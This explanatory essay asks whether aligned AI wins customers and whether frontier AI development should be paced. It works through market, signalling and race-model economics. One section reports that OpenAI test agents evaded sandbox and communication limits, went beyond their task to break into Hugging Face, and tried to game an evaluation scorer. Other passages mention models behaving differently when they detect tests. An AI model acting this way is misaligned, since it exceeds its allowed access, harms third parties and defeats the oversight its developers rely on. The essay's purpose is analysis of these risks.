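# Alignment as a competitive advantage, and the case for slowing AI capability work

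## The two claims and the terms they rest on

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what the people who build and use it intend. Specialists have treated it as a research problem for years. In September 2026, the heads of large AI companies also began to disagree about it publicly, and much of the dispute was about commerce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, answered within days that customers will prefer AI systems that behave well, which gives developers enough reason to make them safe (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). Both men run companies that compete for AI customers, so both have a financial interest in the answer.

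One claim is about what buyers will reward, and the other is about how fast developers should go. Amodei's and Zuckerberg's positions overlap, because Amodei believes that markets reward safety, at least to some extent, and Zuckerberg's company has delayed a model for safety's sake.

### Capability, alignment and trust

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. For example, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* cites Anthropic's October 2026 statement that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, received feedback from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps instead of only answering. A business might let one draft its letters and process its payments. Frontier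 developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

A model's alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The law firm Baker Botts, in advice to companies that deploy agents, likens it to the character of an employee in a position of trust. An agent that sends an email nobody asked for may write it capably, but it has failed at alignment, and the company that deployed it bears the consequences.

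Trust is a buyer's or user's belief that a system will behave well, and trustworthiness is the behaviour that would warrant the belief. Either can exist without the other. Baker Botts points to studies in which models changed their behaviour when they appeared to detect scrutiny. A company that tested such a model for a month under close supervision would wrongly come to trust it. An unknown developer with a better-behaved model might find no buyers. Advertising can raise trust without improving trustworthiness, so a market that rewards trust rewards safety only to the extent that buyers can tell which systems are trustworthy.

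The alignment tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model aligned. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an early finding that language models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) lost some capability through alignment training, while larger ones learned good behaviour alongside their other skills. The tax can also be a loss of time. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that a pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure.

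The border between capability and alignment is blurry. In the discussion under *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant observes that more computing power seems to improve alignment in the everyday sense, because a stronger model such as GPT-4 gives answers closer to what the user meant. By contrast, another says that AI systems with no inner tendency towards good conduct could be very profitable for as long as people managed to contain them. Few would doubt that customers pay for alignment when it simply means doing what they asked. It is harder to say whether they would pay to prevent bad conduct that they never see or that harms somebody else.

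### When alignment could win customers

A competitive differentiator is a property that buyers value, can observe, and cannot soon get from a rival. Alignment must meet all three conditions to bring a developer lasting business.

Zuckerberg's case rests mainly on value. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes him as writing that people will not want agents "that don't do what they ask". This is plausible when misbehaviour affects the user, but weaker when the user and developer intend different things. An agent that declines a harmful request does what its developer intended, but may lose the developer that customer.

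According to Baker Botts, buyers can check published specifications of how a model should behave, assessments by government institutes and independent evaluators, and standard safety benchmarks. But a specification states only what the developer intends, and a model that can detect tests behaves best when it is being tested. A developer's internal caution is even harder to check. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original date. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from one that only claims to be careful, they have no reason to pay the careful one more.

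Competition might make the whole AI industry safer without making alignment a durable advantage for anyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which customers, staff and the press reward safe practice so that rivals adopt it. The race depends on this copying, but alignment can be a lasting differentiator only if rivals cannot copy it. If a laboratory publishes a training method and its competitors adopt it within months, every customer gets a better-behaved model and the inventor keeps at most a brief lead.

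Some incentives to make models safer don't depend on customers' choices. Zuckerberg also appeals to liability, since companies may have to answer in court for harm their systems cause. And if the alignment tax is negative for some technique, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes, a developer who wanted only capability would adopt that technique anyway. Either incentive could make models safer, but that wouldn't be evidence that alignment wins customers.

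### The market claim and the pacing claim

The market claim is a forecast that buyers will come to choose models and agents by how aligned and trustworthy they are, strongly enough that developers who neglect alignment will lose ground. Zuckerberg describes the change as already under way, writing that "trust and alignment are quickly becoming the most important capabilities" that set products apart. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, another LessWrong essay, makes the more conditional claim that aligned AI becomes the competitive choice once reliable and trustworthy decisions have real commercial value. The essay compares aligned AI to solar and wind power, which now undercut fossil fuels in many regions. It says this price advantage followed decades in which people dismissed clean power as a luxury, and that it took deliberate research, policy support and growing scale. The analogy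 therefore supports the forecast better than it supports relying on the market alone to produce aligned AI.

The pacing claim is a recommendation that frontier developers improve capabilities more slowly than they could until alignment catches up. Amodei distinguishes this from halting training or technical progress. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. A pause goes further by stopping a defined kind of work for a period or until developers meet some condition. People who make the pacing claim often argue that competition will not reward safety enough, or soon enough, but the recommendation does not depend on that argument.

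Connecting the two claims requires a premise about timing. A market might reward alignment well but too late, if buyers learn which systems to avoid only after an accident. Even if the market ignores alignment, slowing might not help, because the developers who refuse to slow may be the careless ones.

### Four combinations

Amodei accepts both claims. He calls the effects of the race to the top "very strong" and the race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety for fear of losing its position, "very real". His case for pacing depends largely on how fast AI is advancing, since AI systems have begun to help build their successors. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has an obvious interest here. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, shortly before Amodei's second essay. Karpf (2026) had already remarked in September,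 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive proposed to slow.

Zuckerberg accepts the market claim and rejects an industry-wide slowdown, though not delay itself. He says that Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and that other laboratories can make such decisions alone. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, reasons similarly. "The market forces are already there", he says in Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. He sees no need for new laws and thinks a company that lacks confidence in a product's safety should not release it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* reports his call to accelerate monitoring and containment technology, with AI itself as the monitor. Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models,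 so a general slowdown would presumably reduce its sales.

One can also doubt the market and conclude that developers must slow down together. OpenAI took a mild form of this position on 30 November. Altman and Brockman propose that progress past successive capability thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards, under shared standards, so that more cautious companies do not end up "at a competitive disadvantage", but they still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likens the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although both would do better if both held back. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Karpf considers the status quo a recipe for the worst possible outcomes and looks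 to regulation to change what the market rewards.

The remaining view is that the market will not reward alignment but slowing is still a mistake. Some people have made parts of this case without holding the whole view. Amodei objects to a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His objection would also apply to pacing if the democratic countries' lead were too small for them to give up any of it. Martin describes a fatalism in the industry, the belief that someone will eventually invent whatever people can invent. Anyone who reasons this way must either find another remedy for the market's failure, perhaps stricter liability or public funding for alignment research, or accept the risk.

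### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After that, the participants were arguing about a real incident rather than a hypothetical one.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the conduct back to May. OpenAI was then training research models it did not plan to release, and in many of the training environments it gave agents no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. The agents got around both restrictions and began leaving messages in shared internal software. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how far it went. Their staff closed the routes they had found, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI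 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, is a very difficult test of how well agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident came from those 198. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI reconstructing events. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging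 Face.

According to this account, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass off cheating as a legitimate solution. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. The effort was also pointless because, as OpenAI found, its own version of the scorer lacked the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

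Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement two days later. The agents had obtained limited private data. An internal research model drove most of the activity, under fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the company's production safeguards would have detected the behaviour. OpenAI nonetheless called the incident a "warning shot".

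Amodei argues that the incident shows why capability and alignment should be considered separately, since a swarm of agents with the same misalignment but greater capability could have done catastrophic damage. The incident also poses a problem for the market claim. The model mainly responsible was not for sale, and by OpenAI's account the events did not affect its customers' data or the working of its products. Customers who judged OpenAI by experience would have noticed nothing, and could learn of the incident only from what the companies chose to publish. Other evidence supports Zuckerberg's side. OpenAI attributes much of the conduct to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by means its trainers did not intend, and customers who pay for finished work have good reason to dislike that.

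### What different kinds of evidence can show

A formal model, meaning a mathematical description of developers and their incentives, can show what follows from stated assumptions. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each developer races even if all would prefer that everyone slowed. The model cannot show that actual laboratories face those payoffs. Experiments can isolate a cause, by offering people two models that differ in one respect or by training a model with and without a safety method and measuring the loss, but the setting is artificial and participants usually have little at stake. Market data record choices made with real money, but other factors change at the same time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning that its training delay made headlines, for instance, but Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the stock that same day, which forces index funds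 to buy. Surveys can ask about things that nobody yet sells, including a slowdown, but they record only what people say when nothing is at stake for them. A case report proves that something can happen and may reveal how, but not how often, and it depends on access to records that others may control. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from what they published, although the investigators took no payment and state that, apart from redactions they flagged, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even good evidence of all these kinds would leave the pacing claim partly open, because a recommendation also needs a judgement about how much risk to accept.

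## Why aligned models might win customers: the economic argument and its limits

In 2026 a moderator at Stanford asked Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether safety conflicts with revenue. She replied that most businesses don't want unsafe models and that being safe is "actually really good for business". The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* also reports that she sees a newer tension over how quickly to deploy more capable models. Her company sells AI models, but she might be right for several reasons. An aligned model may do the work better or need less supervision. When rival models are equally capable, customers may choose the more aligned one. A developer known for good practice may also attract staff and customers, which gives its rivals a reason to copy the practice. These arguments don't all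 concern the same kind of alignment, and they fail under different conditions.

### Models that grasp what people want

*Alignment is capability*, an essay from December 2025, argues that a model that understands what people intend is more useful than one that does not. People leave most of their requirements unstated. A manager who tells an agent to cut the company's cloud-computing bill wants the customer database left intact, but would never think to say so. An agent that deletes the database has failed at the job, and the manager will hardly care whether a specialist would call that a failure of capability or of alignment.

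The idea of a negative alignment tax extends this from single tasks to training methods. Its proponents' main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. The method made models less toxic and much better at performing tasks and holding a conversation. The proponents think the large laboratories adopted it mainly because they could not compete without it, rather than out of worry about the dangers of AI.

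However, the example combines two kinds of training. Developers reward a model for answering helpfully and also for refusing dangerous requests. Customers want the help but often complain about the refusals. A developer that told its raters to reward only helpfulness might well get a more saleable model, so refusal training could carry an alignment tax even when the two kinds of training together make the model more saleable. Alignment work also has an opportunity cost. If $1 million of it raises a model's success rate by two percentage points, and the same money spent directly on capability would raise it by five, a developer that chooses alignment gives up three points. Finally, raters can penalise only the faults they recognise, so faults that look like good work can survive the training.

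*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues more optimistically that the pressure to release new models has also produced better tools for aligning them. Rinehart cites Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misconduct, while a second model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says this gave the company its first alignment metric to "hill-climb on", meaning that engineers can adjust the training and keep the changes that improve the score. According to Rinehart, misalignment fell substantially during 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as models became more capable.

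This shows that alignment can improve under competition. It is weaker evidence that customers caused the improvement, because developers had other motives, including their own fears about the technology. Elon Musk's xAI competed in the same market, and Rinehart calls its record "a different story altogether". The scores also come from tests, which some models can detect. Rinehart leaves open whether the trend will hold as capabilities grow.

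### What a buyer saves by not checking

In 1976 Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of having an agent act for a principal into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (commitments that limit its own conduct), and the residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent still decides differently from how the principal would. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this scheme to AI agents. A company that lets an agent do more without approval spends less on monitoring but risks a larger residual loss. A better-aligned agent lowers the residual loss, so its owner can monitor it less.

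A hypothetical example shows when that saving would decide a purchase. Suppose a completed task is worth $100 to a business, which can pay $30 to have a person check the agent's work before it takes effect. The check catches every harmful action. Model A completes 90% of its tasks and takes a harmful action in 0.5% of them. Model B, which is less capable but better aligned, completes 85% and takes a harmful action in 0.05%. The two models cost the same, and the business loses only the $100 when a task isn't completed.

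Let H be the cost in dollars of one harmful action. Without checking, A is worth 90 − 0.005H dollars per task and B is worth 85 − 0.0005H. With checking, A is worth $60 and B is worth $55, regardless of H.

| Cost of one harmful action | A unchecked | A checked | B unchecked | B checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $87.50 | $60 | $84.75 | $55 | A unchecked |
| $6,000 | $60 | $60 | $82 | $55 | B unchecked |
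| $20,000 | −$10 | $60 | $75 | $55 | B unchecked |
| $100,000 | −$410 | $60 | $35 | $55 | A checked |

The two unchecked models are worth the same when 90 − 0.005H = 85 − 0.0005H, which gives an H of about $1,111. Below that, the more capable model, A, is worth more because the extra tasks it completes outweigh the extra harm it does. Unchecked B is worth the same as checked A when 85 − 0.0005H = 60, or H = $50,000. Above that, the business does best to pay for checking, which removes all the harm from either model, so A is again worth more. The better-aligned model, B, is worth more only when H is between about $1,111 and $50,000. Its advantage peaks at $22 per task when H is $6,000, the point at which the business would start to check A.

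The upper limit depends heavily on the assumption that checking is perfect. Human reviewers get tired, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question. If the check catches only 90% of harmful actions, checked A does harm in 0.05% of tasks, as often as unchecked B, so unchecked B is always worth $25 more than checked A. The upper limit then disappears, and B is the better purchase at any H above $1,111. Once H passes about $66,667, the business should check B as well. If the check catches 99%, checked A is the better purchase only when H is between about $55,556 and $111,111. Alignment could therefore matter most to buyers in the highest-stakes work, where even a small share of missed errors is expensive. This assumes that reviewers catch both models' errors equally well. B's advantage would shrink if its rare failures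 were also harder to spot.

Checking may also become more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power and accumulated knowledge are making tasks cheaper to automate, while verifying the results is becoming more expensive because feedback arrives later and experts are scarce. In the example with perfect checking, raising the price of a check from $30 to $50 would move the upper limit from $50,000 to $90,000 and increase B's greatest advantage from $22 to $40 per task. Aligned models may not benefit, though, because the paper predicts that firms under pressure to automate will deploy agents without verification and let hidden risks accumulate. A business that doesn't think about rare harms will behave as if H were small, and will buy A.

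The example also assumed that the buyer knows how often each model does harm, which real buyers don't. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), the classic economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. To be 95% confident that a model takes harmful actions in fewer than 0.5% of tasks, a business would have to check about 600 tasks and find no harm in any of them. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, it would have to check about 6,000, which would cost $180,000 at $30 a check. It would have to start again whenever the developer updated the model, and the results would mean little if the model behaved differently when it was being checked. A large bank might pay for this, but a small firm would have to rely on someone else's assessment.

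### When rival models are equally capable

If B also completed 90% of its tasks, it would be the better purchase at any H up to $60,000. Above that, perfect checking would make the two models equally good. A small difference in alignment can decide a sale when the models are equally capable. Fortune described Anthropic's business in similar terms under the heading "Safety leads to sales." It said that Anthropic studies how to make models follow human intentions and why they produce particular outputs, and that businesses also want models that do what they intend and whose outputs they can understand.

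*Competing on trust in the Age of AI* (Dolen and Islam, 2025) offers historical precedents. In the 1770s the potter Josiah Wedgwood let provincial families order tableware from a pattern book and trust that replacements would match years later. H. J. Heinz sold food when contamination and false labelling were common. His company used clear glass bottles, reformulated its ketchup to avoid chemical preservatives, opened its factories to the press and public, and publicly supported the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Dolen and Islam credit this openness with lasting customer loyalty and a premium market position. They work for PwC, which sells assurance services, and a few famous successes cannot show how many honest firms failed. The examples are still useful because they show how customers came to trust these firms. Wedgwood's customers could compare a new plate with an old one, and Heinz's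 could see the food through the glass. The 1906 Act also bound Heinz's competitors, so market forces alone do not explain the company's success.

Models may not stay equally capable, since each new release can put one developer ahead again. When models are equally capable, customers also give more weight to price, speed and data protection, so alignment would be only one of several reasons to choose a model. And if capabilities converge because developers learn quickly from one another, their alignment methods will probably converge for the same reason, and alignment will no longer determine which model customers choose.

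### The race to the top

Dario Amodei accepts that rivals will copy good practice and makes this the aim of the "race to the top". He describes the strategy as showing that responsible practices are feasible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them, not as building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. His main example is recruiting. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice X. He asks each person who accepts an offer to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and thinks people underestimate these pressures because they are decentralised.

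The labour market has one advantage over the product market here, because AI researchers can judge a laboratory's safety practices far better than most customers can. Laboratories also compete hard for researchers. But the evidence that safety practices attract recruits comes from a chief executive whose company benefits from the story, and who names neither the practices nor the rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite a safety practice whether or not they care about it, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. A rival misled in this way may still adopt a sound safety practice, although it may drop the practice after finding out.

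A race to the top can also be slow. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that competition makes developers fix faults that upset customers, sometimes within days. But Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published the one it often cites as an example that others followed. The essay argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every relevant developer adopts safe enough practices, which it calls the "adoption problem". If four out of five developers adopt a safeguard, the average customer is better protected, but the fifth developer could still cause a catastrophe. The essay therefore calls for regulation that raises the minimum standard alongside the race.

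Copying also reduces the commercial reward for inventing anything. Suppose an alignment method costs $50 million to develop and brings in an extra $10 million of profit a month until rivals have it too. If rivals need eight months to copy it, the inventor gains $30 million. If publishing the details cuts that to three months, the inventor loses $20 million. A developer interested only in profit would keep such a method secret, which would slow the race to the top. Publishing makes commercial sense only if the developer gains something longer-lasting, such as a reputation that attracts researchers. Otherwise, the developer must have a non-commercial motive. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes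 does not.

A more basic problem, which Amodei acknowledges, is that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but a company that stays in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic thereby leads others to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better safety, and he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". How good this tradeoff is depends on how quickly safety practices spread compared with how much faster capabilities improve, and Amodei's recruiting story is evidence only about the spread of practices.

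### Qualities that buyers cannot see

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how hidden quality can ruin a market. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) summarises his example, in which sellers of used cars know which ones are defective ("lemons") and buyers do not. The market for AI models could have the same problem. Suppose buyers would pay $100 a month for a careful developer's model and $40 for a careless developer's, and half the models on sale are of each kind. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer the average, $70. If careful development costs $80 a month per customer, the careful developer must either leave the market or stop being careful. Buyers then expect only careless models and offer $40.

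*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave in a simulated market of this kind. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

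Participants who had no information about the systems learned surprisingly little, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. A label showing each system's measured accuracy helped them avoid lemons, although a third of the lemons also scored high. The label clearly raised their earnings when three or six of the systems were lemons, but not when nine were. Participants who saw everything they needed to identify a good system with certainty still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions.

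Both results count against the market claim, because people were poor at discovering quality from experience and underused a system whose quality they could see. However, the experiment used small payments and fixed prices, and a company's purchasing department might do better. It also measured accuracy rather than alignment, which is harder to observe. Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. A patient who recovers from an operation, for example, may never know whether it was necessary. Similarly, the owner of an agent that has placed forty orders can see the orders, but cannot see the reasoning or other actions behind them unless the system keeps good records. A badly aligned agent may appear to work perfectly until a rare situation arises.

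Volkswagen's diesel cars show that quality often stays hidden because checking it takes effort. Buyers thought they were getting low-emission cars. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) notes that anyone with a car could have found the truth by changing the testing method, but that doing so was hard. AI models that behave better when they detect a test create the same difficulty.

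A developer can profit from appearing safe. Erlei and colleagues note that providers of AI systems have an incentive to reveal favourable information, hide unfavourable information, and make the rest complicated. Anthropic is an obvious case, since TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described its reputation as the most cautious AI company as early as 2024. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's governance is weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The post also reports that the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements and dropped them only after the public had criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. Anthropic may still deserve its reputation, but ordinary customers have little means of checking.

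A market can sometimes survive even when buyers can't judge quality, if sellers are liable for results. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated such markets with AI models as both the expert sellers and their customers. When the rules obliged experts to solve the customer's problem, every customer used an expert, even though all but one type of expert overcharged. Liability would be harder to apply to an AI agent whose harmful actions nobody notices.

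### Audits and guarantees as signals

Buyers who cannot see quality can still infer it from what sellers do. If disclosure were free and buyers could verify it, the safest developer would publish its record to stand out. Buyers would then suspect everyone who stayed silent, so the next safest would publish too, and so on until only the least safe stayed silent. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that this process often stops early because sellers disclose selectively. Independent verification helps. For instance, after hygiene report cards were introduced, restaurants improved their practices and customers moved to the cleaner ones. Public report cards in healthcare also changed providers' behaviour, but some responded by selecting their patients.

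The economist Michael Spence's signalling theory explains when such a certificate is informative. Suppose that being believed safe is worth $80 million to a developer. An independent audit costs a careful developer $20 million and a careless one $120 million, because the careless one would first have to repair its models. The careful developer gains $60 million by taking the audit. The careless one would lose $40 million, so it skips the audit, and buyers can tell the two apart by who took it. Now suppose the careless developer can pass for $50 million, perhaps by training its model to recognise the audit and behave well during it. It then gains $30 million, so both developers take the audit, and buyers can no longer tell from a pass which one is careful.

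Greater demand for safety can make this worse. If being believed safe were worth 15, the careless developer would gain 3 even at the original cost of 12. So an audit that worked when few customers cared about safety could fail once many did, unless the auditors made it harder to pass. Amodei wants the law to require assessors with employee-like access inside a developer, who would presumably be harder to fool than outsiders who see only the finished model.

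A developer can send a similar signal without an auditor by offering a guarantee. Suppose a harmful action costs the customer $10,000 and the developer promises to pay. At the harm rates in the checking example, the promise costs the developer of B an average of $5 per task and the developer of A $50. If customers would pay $20 more per task for the guarantee, only B's developer can profitably offer it. But the customer has to notice the harm and prove that the agent caused it, and the developer has to be able to pay, which no company could do after a catastrophe.

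### Harm to people outside the sale

A guarantee to the customer also doesn't protect anyone else. Emissions from Volkswagen's cars harmed people who had never bought one, and a driver who knew about the emissions might have bought the car anyway. Much of the damage that worries alignment researchers would also fall on people other than the customer. For example, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not their customer.

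When buyers do bear the cost of accidents, competition can support safety well. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. They might be travel agencies with chatbots, which lose money or reputation when a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice. The agencies and the provider can each pay for additional safety training. Competition leads the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. (Intense competition can also have the opposite effect, since it reduces the profits from which agencies fund their investment.)

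The provider may invest too little in training that makes every agency's chatbot safer, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the benefit. Suppose $10 of extra training would save each of ten agencies $3. The net gain would be $20, but a provider that could recover only 30% of the $30 saved would lose $1 and would not do the training. This matters for the market claim because frontier developers play the provider's role in Tsoy's model. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

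Buyers' preferences can work against people's wider interests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that market competition did not prevent the spread of recommendation algorithms and addictive content, which it says harmed social cohesion and individual welfare. How much harm they did is open to debate, but users kept returning to these services, so companies had little commercial reason to change them.

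*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) formally models a harm that everyone shares. Each firm chooses how much work to delegate to AI agents, which divert some of their capacity from the owner's aims to whatever raises their own reward. The total diversion across all firms determines the probability of an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output, but no single firm's choice noticeably changes that total. Better information about the agents would not solve this problem, because the model assumes that owners already know what their agents' reward measures and foresee how the agents will respond to it.

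Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and each additional project that a firm delegates to an AI agent earns it $100 but adds $500 to an expected loss that all the firms share equally. The firm bears only 50 cents of that loss, so it goes ahead. If every firm does the same, each gains $100 and loses $500. A better-aligned agent that removed the risk would save the economy $500 per project, but a firm that considered only its own share would pay at most 50 cents extra per project for it.

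## Models of a race between developers

Firms that add to a common danger often do so because each bears only a small part of it. A frontier developer may also take risks because it fears that a rival will build advanced AI first. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of such races. The models show, under given assumptions, how much safety remains under competition, how strongly buyers would have to reward safety to make up for the loss, and when a developer gains by slowing down even though its rivals don't.

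### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Many later models start from this one. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

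A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 5, a weak team can rarely overtake a strong one by being less careful, but if μ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on how many precautions each team drops.

A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

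Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams all face the same choice, so in a symmetric equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its choice alone, they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

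- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so se/μ = 1/n. This gives s = μ/(ne), capped at 1. With μ = e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because a team that would probably lose risks little by making its own victory unsafe. Halving the enmity to 0.5 would double the safety levels to 1 and 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

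The paper's most surprising result concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it is less careful when its lead is smaller. The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

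| Teams | μ | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest in every row of the table when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse for teams to know every team's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters.

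These results assume that the race has a single finishing line and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt the second assumption, since an unreleased internal OpenAI model was mainly responsible. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, notes that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause a catastrophe, pausing is the only equilibrium in a wider range of cases. A developer then remains in danger whether it wins or loses, even if it is careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that assuming a disaster harms every firm equally is also a simplification. The teams in these models also choose only once, so they have no reputation to protect and can't learn from a small accident.

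### Adding buyers to the race

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no customers either. The following extension of their formula, which is not in their paper, adds customers. Suppose that buyers pay more for safer AI, and that a developer spends the extra revenue on computing power and researchers, recovering a share w of the speed it loses to safety. Its score becomes c − (1 − w)s. Lowering safety by ε now raises its chance of winning by only ε(1 − w)/μ, while the expected loss is still ε/n. Equilibrium safety is therefore μ/(ne(1 − w)), again with a maximum of 1.

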